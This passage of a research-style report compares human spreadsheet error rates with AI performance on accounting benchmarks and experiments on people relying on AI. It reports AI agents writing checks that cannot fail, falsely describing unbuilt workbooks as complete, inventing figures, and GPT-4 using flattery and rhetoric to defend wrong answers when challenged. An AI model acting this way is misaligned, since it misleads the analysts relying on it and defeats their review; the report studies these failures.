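| Audit | Spreadsheets | Cells with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | 7 | 0.4% |
| Powell and colleagues | 50 | 0.8% to 1.8% |
| Hicks | 1 | 1.2% |
| Lukasic | 2 | 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Clermont | 3 | 3.0% |

These rates differ partly because the auditors counted different things. Clermont's 3.0% includes poor practices as well as wrong numbers. Only 241 of the 1,832 cells he identified had quantitative errors, which is 0.4% of all cells in the three workbooks. Butler and Powell's team calculated their rates from formula cells only. They also counted copies, so one wrong formula copied across a year of monthly columns could add 12 wrong cells.

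Auditors also miss errors. If Powell's team found 60% of them, the average in the inspection experiments, the true rate would be between 1.3% and 3.0%, still below 3.9% but not by much. Laboratory rates therefore probably overstate the error rate in finished business spreadsheets, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but the objection doesn't justify ignoring the laboratory rates. Business spreadsheets are so much larger than laboratory ones that a lower rate can still leave far more errors in each file.

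All these spreadsheets long predate generative AI, so the audits can serve as a baseline for AI-built workbooks but can't show whether those are better or worse. To compare them, auditors would have to apply the same rules to hand-built and AI-built workbooks that do similar jobs at the same firms. Finding an error in 94% of the AI-built ones would mean little, since Powell's team found the same in hand-built spreadsheets. The share with an error that changed an important figure by 5% or more would be more informative.

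Such a comparison would also face a new problem, because an analyst who asked an AI tool for a workbook may not know why a formula refers to one cell instead of another. In the 25-spreadsheet audit, conversations with the developers ruled out 264 of the 381 suspected errors. Without such explanations, auditors might count as errors formulas that a developer could have justified, or accept wrong ones because nobody can say what they were meant to do.

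## How often AI gets accounting and spreadsheet work wrong

Most large spreadsheets that people build without AI contain errors, so an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect to do better. Researchers have tested many AI models working alone on spreadsheets and bookkeeping. Developers replace their models every few months, so a test score means little without the model's name and a date.

### Completing and repairing workbooks

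*SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) has 321 tasks based on company reports and filings. Finance professionals built complete workbooks, then turned each into a task by deleting part of it, planting errors or asking for a chart. Two other professionals solved every task independently to make sure it had one right answer. The average workbook has about 12 worksheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells.

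The researchers scored most tasks in two ways. The cell score is the share of the cells needing a change that end up with the right value. The task score counts a task as correct only if every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version, including cells the model should have left alone. For charts, an AI judge applied a checklist. These are the results for the two best of eight models, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, date to 26 March 2026:

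| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, cells right | Claude Opus 4.6, tasks right | GPT-5.2, tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 92% | 53% | 35% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 90% | 34% | 33% |
| Debugging | 100 | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Charts | 24 | n/a | 63% | 46% |
| **All** | **321** | **77%** | **35%** | **27%** |

In the debugging tasks, the models had to find and fix errors without knowing where they were. The cell scores varied widely by type of error:

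| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 87% | 20% |
| Misconfigured lookup | 58% | 48% |
| Fixed and relative references confused | 57% | 32% |
| Inconsistent colour coding | 49% | 62% |
| Mismatched units | 45% | 32% |
| Broken reference to another sheet | 44% | 44% |
| Double counting | 40% | 57% |
| Number typed into a formula | 40% | 31% |
| Average over the wrong range | 27% | 38% |
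| Formula that shows an error message | 18% | 22% |

Errors that display an error message are easy to see, but they were the hardest for Opus to fix because the cause is often a broken reference several sheets away. The scores therefore measure repair, not detection. In one workbook, Opus found all three double-counting errors but fixed only two. It left the third unchanged as too uncertain, and one figure stayed 15% too high. In another workbook, the only errors were in font colours, but Opus changed a correct value of −0.3 to 0.3.

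Some of the failures are harmless, such as a wrong font colour, and the researchers acknowledge that exact matching may reject some equivalent solutions. But the products that analysts use did no better. On 30 of the harder tasks, Claude for Excel, the best of four spreadsheet assistants, got 15% right.

### Building a model from scratch

Newer AI models have since replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them in October on 101 tasks that require a whole financial model, such as a company valuation or a debt schedule. The hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The researchers ran 20 agents, each an AI model with software for working on files, and gave them all a style guide like one a firm would give its staff.

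To pass, a workbook had to give the right answer to every question about its results and break at most a few of over 100 rules, such as using clear labels and keeping typed-in numbers out of formulas. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's coding tool, Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

That doesn't mean 84% of its workbooks had wrong numbers. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly 59% of the time on tasks of at least medium difficulty, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. One task had 130 questions about a ten-year daily forecast, and a single wrong answer meant failure. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Cowork product, got all 130 right. Its workbook still failed, partly because it contained fixed dates that someone would have to edit by hand before reusing the workbook. Panko and Halverson would have called the fixed dates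 a qualitative error.

Some of the workbooks also contained checks that could hardly fail. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the cell summarising all the checks could show "OK" when some of them were broken. One formula counted cells containing the word "FAIL" but ignored cells with error messages. An analyst who trusts that summary cell will make a missed-alert error, however carefully they review the rest of the workbook.

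### Comparing these scores with human error rates

Opus 4.6 failed 66% of the financial modelling tasks, and people get 3.9% of cells wrong in laboratory experiments. These rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of cells. The modelling tasks require changes to an average of 1,165 cells, and one wrong cell is enough to fail. If errors were independent, a cell error rate of 0.09% would make about two-thirds of tasks that size fail, and the human rate of 3.9% would make practically all of them fail.

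The cell scores aren't comparable either. Opus got 10% of the cells in these tasks wrong, but that includes cells whose formulas are correct but depend on a wrong cell. Panko's 3.9% counts each error once, in the cell where it occurs.

It makes more sense to compare error rates on whole tasks, preferably the same one. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) describes a set of tests called FLARE, in which 20 models had to work out a bid for building a wall, a problem Panko had earlier given to students. Four of the models (20%) got the bid wrong, while 38% of the students' spreadsheets contained an error. But Thorne checked only the final bids, while Panko looked for errors anywhere in the spreadsheet. The problem had also been in print since 1998, so it may have been in the models' training data.

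Nobody has published human scores for the harder tests. Poeltl and colleagues report none, and the professionals who checked that the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* had unambiguous answers did not take the test themselves. Experienced people leave so many errors in much smaller spreadsheets that many of them might also fail these tests.

### Finding planted errors

Thorne also seeded 12 errors in a small profit and loss spreadsheet for a computer chip factory and gave it to 20 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini found two. The average was eight, or 67%, slightly above the 60% that people found in inspection experiments. However, Thorne described the errors, which included misspelled headings, as fairly obvious. The score also did not account for correct cells that a model flagged as errors.

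The score of 12 out of 12 is a poor guide to performance on other spreadsheets. A second spreadsheet, with formulas that classify triangles, had four seeded errors, and a model could earn one point for detecting each and one for fixing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one out of eight, and the best model, from Meta, scored three. No model noticed that the formulas for the shortest and middle sides returned the wrong variable.

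In the chip factory spreadsheet, the better models usually found wrong formulas but often missed slips, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500. People in Panko's 1999 inspection experiment showed roughly the opposite pattern, so a person and an AI tool might catch more errors together than either would alone. But Thorne tested the models in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek have since replaced them, so the weakness with slips may be gone.

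### Bookkeeping and the monthly close

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports the scores of nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, built the test with the finance software company Ramp. Accountants invented ten companies, each at the end of a month, and wrote tasks such as reconciling an account or calculating accruals. A typical task requires finding and reading seven or eight files, and some files contradict each other by design. An AI judge marked each answer against about 14 criteria.

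Anthropic's Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56%. It did best on reconciliation (59%) and worst on schedules and accruals (51%). Models got whole tasks right much less often. Each model tried each task eight times, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, produced at least one fully correct answer on 21.5% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was right all eight times on 2.6% of tasks, and no model did better. Consistency matters more to a firm, because an accountant with eight different answers still has to work out which one is right.

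Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that faulty reasoning was the main cause of 59% to 79% of the failures examined from the top three models. It gives the example of a model that identifies a discrepancy early on, then leaves it out of the final journal entry or contradicts it. A reviewer who saw the model identify the discrepancy could easily assume that the model had resolved it.

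The planted contradictions probably make these tasks harder than an ordinary month's work. Software vendors report better results on routine jobs. According to ERP News, models got over 90% of transaction classifications and journal entries right in a 2026 test by DualEntry, but did much worse on the monthly close. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model, a version of Grok, missed about one task in six overall. Another vendor, Digits, gave the same 2,000 transactions to AI models and outsourced accountants, and reported in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* that the models did better. Both vendors sell accounting software that uses AI, so neither is neutral, but it is plausible that models already match people at classifying transactions.

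In *APEX-Accounting*, a mistake in one task can't affect the next, but in real books it can carry over because each month starts from the previous month's balances. AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose released in 2025, tested how models handle this using a year of records from a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month. Their performance got worse as the year went on.

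Suppose a firm accrues £2,000 in January for an electricity bill that hasn't arrived. When the bill comes in February, someone has to reverse the accrual. If nobody does, the books count the electricity twice, and the £2,000 liability stays on the balance sheet until someone notices. Suppose also that an AI tool has a 10% chance of adding a mistake like this each month. A test that starts every month from clean books would find a 10% failure rate. But if nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance that December's books contain at least one is 72%.

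### Slips, wrong logic, omissions and inventions

AI models make all three of Panko and Halverson's kinds of error. They also invent things, which the older classification has no category for.

| Kind of error | Share of people's errors in three experiments | Examples from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 3% to 41% | 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| Wrong logic | 28% to 45% | A full month's salary paid twice a month |
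| Omission | 21% to 53% | One of two changes in what customers owe left out |
| Invention | Not counted | A payment that nobody made |

Poeltl and colleagues looked for the cause of every wrong answer in their October test. Misread instructions accounted for 44% of the errors and poor professional judgement for 28%, as when the AI compared a profit that included other income with a budget that excluded it. Another 15% were technical failures, such as blank answer cells, and 11% were mistakes in carrying out clear instructions.

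Among the strongest models, the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the failures, and errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. For the other agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. Stronger models thus seem to make far fewer slips but still make errors of interpretation. People find these harder to spot, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the tools improve.

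Agents leave things out even in very easy tasks. In *MBABench* (May 2026), an earlier version of the October test, agents included an increase in the money customers owed but left out a decrease, which made the second year's cash $100,000 too low. Omissions were also the most common error in the accounting problems of *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), where agents had to keep a record of payments mentioned in a conversation. They also entered some payments twice and made others up. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment for a "sandwich", a word that nobody had used in the conversation.

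Invented figures are hard to find because they look like the figures around them. *FrontierFinance* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 sometimes put fabricated values among otherwise valid results. The models also often replaced formulas with typed-in numbers, so a reviewer could not trace where a figure came from. In *MBABench*, Grok 4.20's output described a complete 30-year model with numerical answers, but it had not written any new formulas. A false report like this may do more harm than a wrong cell, because it gives the analyst a reason not to check the spreadsheet. None of these tests gives a rate for fabrication, so they can't show how common it is.

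### One wrong formula in many places

In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) argue that AI may reduce small slips, such as typing mistakes, but also create errors that repeat consistently. Whether a generated formula is right or wrong, it may stay that way everywhere someone reuses it.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* describes a case in which Opus 4.6 had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio for every period in a model of Procter & Gamble. It copied the definition of debt from the formula for a different ratio, so it included short-term borrowing, while the experts' version counted only long-term borrowing. This single misunderstanding affected the whole row, and in one period the result was 0.46 instead of 0.23.

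The same thing can happen across many workbooks. Suppose an accounting firm prepares sales forecasts for 50 clients whose sales plans already include growth, and an analyst or an AI tool has a 10% chance of adding the growth again. If 50 analysts build one forecast each, their mistakes are independent. If one AI tool builds them all from the same instructions, it might interpret the plans the same way every time and make the mistake in all 50 forecasts or in none.

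| Who builds the forecasts | Average number wrong | Chance that none is wrong | Chance that all 50 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 analysts | 5 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| One AI tool, same mistake every time | 5 | 90% | 10% |

The analysts and the tool have the same error rate, but the usual formula, which multiplies the chances of each forecast being right, works only for the analysts. For the tool, it would put the chance of at least one wrong forecast at 99.5% instead of the actual 10%, and would suggest that a disaster affecting every client is impossible.

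A manager who compares the analysts' forecasts might notice if five clients are growing suspiciously fast, but if all 50 forecasts contain the same mistake, none stands out. The auditing software that Powell and his colleagues used has the same limitation. It flags cells that break a pattern, so it wouldn't flag a formula that is wrong in the same way on every line. But a reviewer who finds the mistake by checking one forecast thoroughly can then correct all 50.

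Real tools fall somewhere between these extremes, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, by the vendor GPT for Work, describes a re-run of 11 tasks from the original SpreadsheetBench that its product, using Opus 4.7, had got wrong. The product got seven of them right in at least half of ten new attempts, but failed three every time.

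### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several models offers less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *MBABench*, all four agents that worked properly made the same omission, which left cash $100,000 too low. In the October test, seven agents misread one question in the same way and gave a balance of $933.6 million instead of a movement of $26.4 million. The four models that got Thorne's wall bid wrong gave only two different wrong answers, ignoring differences of about £1.

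These cases are less conclusive than they look. The 20 agents in the October test ran on only eight models, so the seven that misread the question may have used only a few of them. Some questions may also be easy for anyone to misread. Students who did the wall task often left out the same numbers, so shared errors need not come from a shared training method. In one of Thorne's logic puzzles, 12 of 16 models gave the same wrong answer, but with so much agreement, the answer key may have been wrong.

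Other results suggest that different models often fail on different problems. In GPT for Work's test of the same 11 tasks, Opus 4.6 got nine right at least half the time, and GPT-5.5 got eight. In the debugging tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Opus 4.6 scored 87% on wrong-sign errors and GPT-5.2 scored 20%, but GPT-5.2 did better on double counting.

The tests so far don't measure how much models' errors overlap in ordinary accounting work. That overlap matters a great deal to a firm that uses one model to check another. If two models each get 10% of forecasts wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of forecasts. If they get the same forecasts wrong, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second model will make the firm more confident without catching any errors.

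## Experiments with people who use generative AI at work

AI models working alone still get many accounting tasks wrong, but in most firms a person reads the output before anyone relies on it. Experiments that include a human reviewer can measure how many of the AI's errors go uncorrected and how much people gain when the AI is right.

### A business case chosen to mislead the AI

One of the earliest large experiments took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, who describe it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), randomly assigned 758 early-career consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

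About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that included dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 helped with them. Graders who didn't know who had used AI gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to unaided work, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4, and 5.9 to work done with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants with AI also finished more of the steps and took about a quarter less time. Both halves of the group gained from using AI, the weaker half more than the stronger.

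The other 373 consultants worked on a case like the ones BCG uses in job interviews. They received interviews with a fictional company's employees and a spreadsheet of its financial data, and had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if someone simply gave it the instructions and files.

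| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Quality of argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The two groups with AI combined were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. Participants had an incentive to do well, because BCG told supervisors who the best performers were, which could affect bonuses. The group that had the introduction to prompting did worst, although the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

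The last column of the table shows that AI improved the arguments for wrong recommendations as well as right ones, as scored by graders who did not know which brand was the right answer. After adjusting for other differences, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7, while a right one written without AI averaged about 6. A manager who chose between the two by how well they were argued would pick the wrong one. The exact gap is uncertain because only 20 people in the unaided group got the case wrong.

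Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single case, which they chose because GPT-4 would struggle with it. It shows that access to AI can make capable people less accurate at work they know well, but not how often that happens in a normal week.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

An earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people become less careful when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The AI was not generative and only recommended whether to interview each applicant. Recruiters had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI whose advice was right about 75%, about 85%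 or 100% of the time, and knew which kind they had.

Dell'Acqua's theory resembles the cost rule for checking. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, who can always reach it by making an effort that costs 0.2. Making the effort is then worth 0.8. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the effort is worth making, and the recruiter gets every decision right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, it is better to follow the AI, and the recruiter is right only 85% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter has behaved sensibly. (In the full model, the AI is surer about some applicants than others.)

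The recruiters behaved partly as the theory predicts. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications, made less effort and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate than those with the worse AI, but the difference was tiny. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, puts the recruiters' accuracy at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one.

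Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything the better AI recommended. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected more than one recommendation in ten, and more right ones than wrong ones. Their accuracy therefore suffered mainly because they relied on the AI too little. Collins points out that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI, which may have caused the difference between them. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people work less hard when their advice is better, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

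### When researchers control the AI's errors

The BCG experiment compared people with and without an AI that performed poorly on the case. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also controlled whether the AI was right on each question. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

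The first of their three experiments had 359 participants in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants did not know this, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), whereas Skitka had warned her participants that the cockpit aid could be wrong.

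People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning. However, someone who gives the AI's wrong answer has not necessarily stopped reasoning, because many people reach the same wrong answer on their own. The chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions, and people consulted it on 53% of them. Assuming it had no effect on the questions where people did not consult it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations.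 About two-thirds of the wrong answers that people accepted probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway.

The chatbot also raised people's self-rated overall confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although it was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. The students who built Panko's spreadsheets were overconfident without any AI, so the chatbot made an existing problem worse.

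Pay and feedback do not seem to solve the problem. In their other two experiments, Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure, and gave some feedback and a reward for each right answer. These changes affected overall performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, in which the researchers deliberately used an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions. People got 27% right without AI and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with AI to 16%. People admitted that they didn't know 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time with it. In accounting, that could mean fewer blank cells and more wrong figures that look plausible, which are harder to notice.

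### Arguing with the AI

People who doubt an AI's answer often ask the AI about it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick analysed the conversations to see how GPT-4 responded when consultants asked it to justify its answer or pointed out problems.

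The AI's replies usually defended the original recommendation, and did so more strongly as the consultants kept challenging it. The first replies added supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, later replies added apologies, flattery and promises of transparency without changing the recommendation. After further challenges, the replies combined claims of credibility, more arguments and attempts to build rapport. One reply apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

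Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool whether its forecast counts growth twice. The tool might reply with a long explanation of why 5% growth is reasonable, without answering the question. The analyst could find out in a minute by asking the sales team, but may now feel that the forecast has been checked.

Walsh does not say how many of the 72 consultants gave in, so the study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote but weak evidence of its effect. The study probably used the conversations from the misleading case in the BCG experiment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, the same number who had AI for that case. If so, the 72 would be the ones who tried to validate the AI's answer. The total of 4,339 prompts also fits, since it averages about 18 each for 244 consultants but 60 each for 72, and 18 is much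 more plausible for a half-hour task.

Downes objects that the study used an AI model from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer, in which case GPT-4's defense of its answer was justified. The model's age is a limitation, because developers have since changed how their models respond to criticism. The second objection is less convincing if this was the same case, since 84.5% of consultants without AI agreed on the answer. They could still have been wrong, but so much agreement would be surprising if the question had no right answer.

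### How analysts check an AI's analysis

Most of these experiments recorded people's final answers but not how they checked the AI's work. Gu and colleagues instead watched 22 professional analysts verify analyses produced by an AI tool. O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the study says that the analysts first checked the steps the tool had taken. When something looked wrong, they turned to the data and to whether the results made sense.

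In the furniture supplier's forecast, checking the procedure would reveal the total that leaves out the last line but not the mistyped desk price, because the formula that uses the price is correct. Starting with the procedure is sensible, but an analyst who checks the data only after noticing a problem will miss data errors in a workbook whose formulas look correct. Gu's study was observational and had 22 participants, so it can't show how often this happens.

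Other research that O'Brien and colleagues review suggests that how people check AI output depends on what they knew before they asked for it. Barke and colleagues found that programmers sometimes use an AI tool to finish code they already have in mind and sometimes to explore possible approaches, and evaluate its output differently in each case. Similarly, an analyst can compare the formula in a cell with the one they expected, but has nothing to compare the output with after asking the tool to suggest a method for forecasting returns.

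A manager can't learn much from an analyst's own view of how well they checked. O'Brien and colleagues collected accounts from researchers who write code and found no reliable connection between their confidence in their evaluation of AI output and the checks they reported. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Checking the data by eye worked for Gu's analysts, but another study found that it could make people overconfident in wrong results.

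### Not looking, not knowing and being persuaded

Suppose three analysts each receive a generated forecast that adds 5% growth to a sales plan that already includes it. Ana never opens the formulas. Ben reads them carefully but doesn't know how the sales team makes its plans, so he misses the error. Cara suspects that the growth is counted twice, asks the tool, gets a confident explanation and drops the matter. All three send out the same wrong total, but only Ana has been complacent. Telling people to check more might help her. Ben needs a reviewer who knows the sales team, and Cara needs evidence from outside the tool.

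The recruiter experiment has the most direct evidence that people did not look at the material themselves, because the website recorded which parts of each application recruiters opened and how long they spent on it. Consultants with AI also spent 7 to 11 minutes less on the BCG case, but this is harder to interpret because GPT-4 may have saved them some reading. If the 72 consultants in the persuasion study were the only ones of the 244 who tried to validate the answer in the chat, about 70% did not try to validate it there, though some of them may have checked it against the spreadsheet and interviews instead.

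In the experiment that The Next Web describes, bonuses for accuracy recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Bonuses should mostly affect people who could find the error but don't bother to look, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the bonuses may have been too small to persuade everyone to check.

Lack of knowledge can't easily explain why AI lowered accuracy on the BCG case. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so about 84.5% of the consultants with AI could presumably have solved it alone. But someone who can solve a case may still miss what is wrong with another person's well-argued solution. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), asking people about the assumptions in an AI's plan reduced over-reliance, which suggests that some people can spot a problem once they know where to look.

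Ability seems to have mattered more in the laboratory. Shaw and Nave measured participants' fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. People who enjoyed it more consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they were not detectably better at rejecting its wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence were much better at rejecting them. Enjoying effortful thinking may therefore help mostly by making people less likely to consult the chatbot, while judging a wrong answer may require ability. These are correlations, however, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a weaker effect of enjoying effortful thinking on rejecting wrong answers.

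Subject knowledge does not always predict who benefits from AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 university students spent three days studying how AI language models work, using either ChatGPT or other resources, and then took an exam. Those with ChatGPT did better on average. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted how much a student gained, but skill at questioning an AI and verifying its output did. Students with little of this skill gained little or did worse. The exam tested what students had learned, not whether they had caught ChatGPT's errors, so it is only indirect evidence about checking. The finding about prior knowledge also may not apply to complete beginners. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which novice programmers struggled to understand generated code even when it was correct.

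Nobody yet knows how much persuasion adds to the number of wrong answers. If consultants with AI had been right as often as those without it, about 38 of the 244 would have got the BCG case wrong, but 85 did. Because 72 consultants challenged GPT-4, persuasion could account for nearly all of the 47 extra wrong answers or almost none. To find out, researchers would have to record what people believed before and after they challenged the AI, and compare a model that defends its answer with one that only shows the evidence.

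### When AI help improves accuracy

AI raised the quality of the shoe proposals and the students' exam scores, and both groups of recruiters with imperfect AI did slightly better than those without it. Even in Shaw and Nave's laboratory, where the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it got about 51% of questions right, compared with 46% for people working alone. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. If people used it the same way, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would improve accuracy on these questions.

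The figure is so low because people were already bad at the questions. The consultants were much better at the BCG case, so an AI that gave the right answer could have raised their accuracy by at most 15.5 points, while GPT-4 lowered it by 19. To avoid lowering average accuracy on cases like that, an AI would have to be right more than 55% of the time, even if everyone who used it answered correctly whenever it was right. Experts need a more reliable tool than beginners do, so a firm that tests a tool on junior staff may overestimate how much it helps senior staff.

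These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. They are also based on puzzles and a consulting case rather than accounting work, although Choi and Xie have run a trial with accountants.

### Whether the results hold for stronger models

The models in the best-known of these experiments are now old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can succeed at a task that earlier models got wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on a wide range of clearly specified tasks with limited scope, but that people still have an advantage in long projects and in calibration, which means being confident only when they are likely to be right. A current model might well solve the BCG case, so the 19-point loss is a poor estimate of what would happen if consultants did the same case today.

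Newer models still make this kind of mistake, though. GPT-4 failed because details in the interviews changed the meaning of the numbers. When Poeltl and colleagues tested agents on financial models in October 2026, most of the strongest agents' failures also came from misread instructions and poor judgement. A consultant who uses a current model is less likely to get a wrong answer, but may be no better at noticing one.

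Shaw and Nave's results depend less on the age of the model, because the researchers decided when it would be wrong. But their chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions, and earlier research on automation suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Participants could also have found the chatbot's errors with a minute's thought. The errors that strong models still make in accounting are often harder to find, so people doing office work might accept more than the 80% of wrong answers that participants accepted.

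People can accept most of a strong model's errors and still be more accurate than they were without it. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% of the questions right, up from 46%. Only about one in nine of their remaining errors would have been on questions the chatbot got wrong. Most of the others would have come from people who didn't ask it. When an AI tool builds an analyst's whole workbook, however, it has already answered every question, and the analyst has to find any errors left in the file.

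## Records and surveys from firms that use AI

Some firms' accounting records cover months of ordinary work, with real clients and no planted errors. Experiments can't show what happens under those conditions. In surveys, thousands of people have also described how they check AI output and said whether they have missed mistakes in it.

### Accountants with AI software

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT carried out the most detailed study of accountants who use generative AI. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that makes AI-based accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the software can classify transactions, summarise contracts and look for anomalies in the books.

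Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* describes a survey in which accountants gave details of three consecutive workweeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and how they divided their time. It reports that those who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week and billed 21% more hours than those who didn't. They also moved about 8.5% of their working time (roughly three and a half hours in a 40-hour week) from data entry to tasks such as quality assurance and communicating with clients.

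Accountants using AI finished the monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of three. They also sorted transactions into 12% more accounts. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting payroll into categories such as bonuses and benefits.

Nobody assigned these accountants to use AI, so AI may not have caused all the differences. A well-run firm might both adopt new software early and close its books early. The survey may also have included few heavy users. MIT Sloan says about 10% of respondents, or some 28 people, used AI in their daily routines.

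In the survey, accountants who use AI serve 55% more clients but bill only 21% more hours, which works out to about 22% less time per client. The averages don't show whether they spend less time on data entry or look less closely at each client's books.

### Whether these measures count errors

Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* quotes the study's conclusion that AI can improve "both the timeliness and precision of financial reporting". But the speed of the close and the number of accounts don't measure errors, and both could improve at a firm that checked less.

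A faster monthly close could mean that clerks are skipping reconciliation, since tracing a difference between the ledger and the bank statement takes time. It could also mean that the tool makes fewer wrong entries, which leaves less to correct at the end of the month. The extra time for quality assurance makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but it doesn't show how many errors anyone found.

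Adding accounts makes a ledger more informative only if transactions are recorded in the right ones. Suppose the furniture supplier's ledger grows from 50 accounts to 56, an increase of 12%, partly because the software splits "transport" into "deliveries" and "vehicle repairs". If the software then records half the delivery charges as repairs, the ledger still has 56 accounts, but it contains an error that was impossible when one account covered both.

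Murray reports that nearly half of the accountants said generative AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy, but 62% were concerned about errors it might introduce.

### Mistakes the software is confident about

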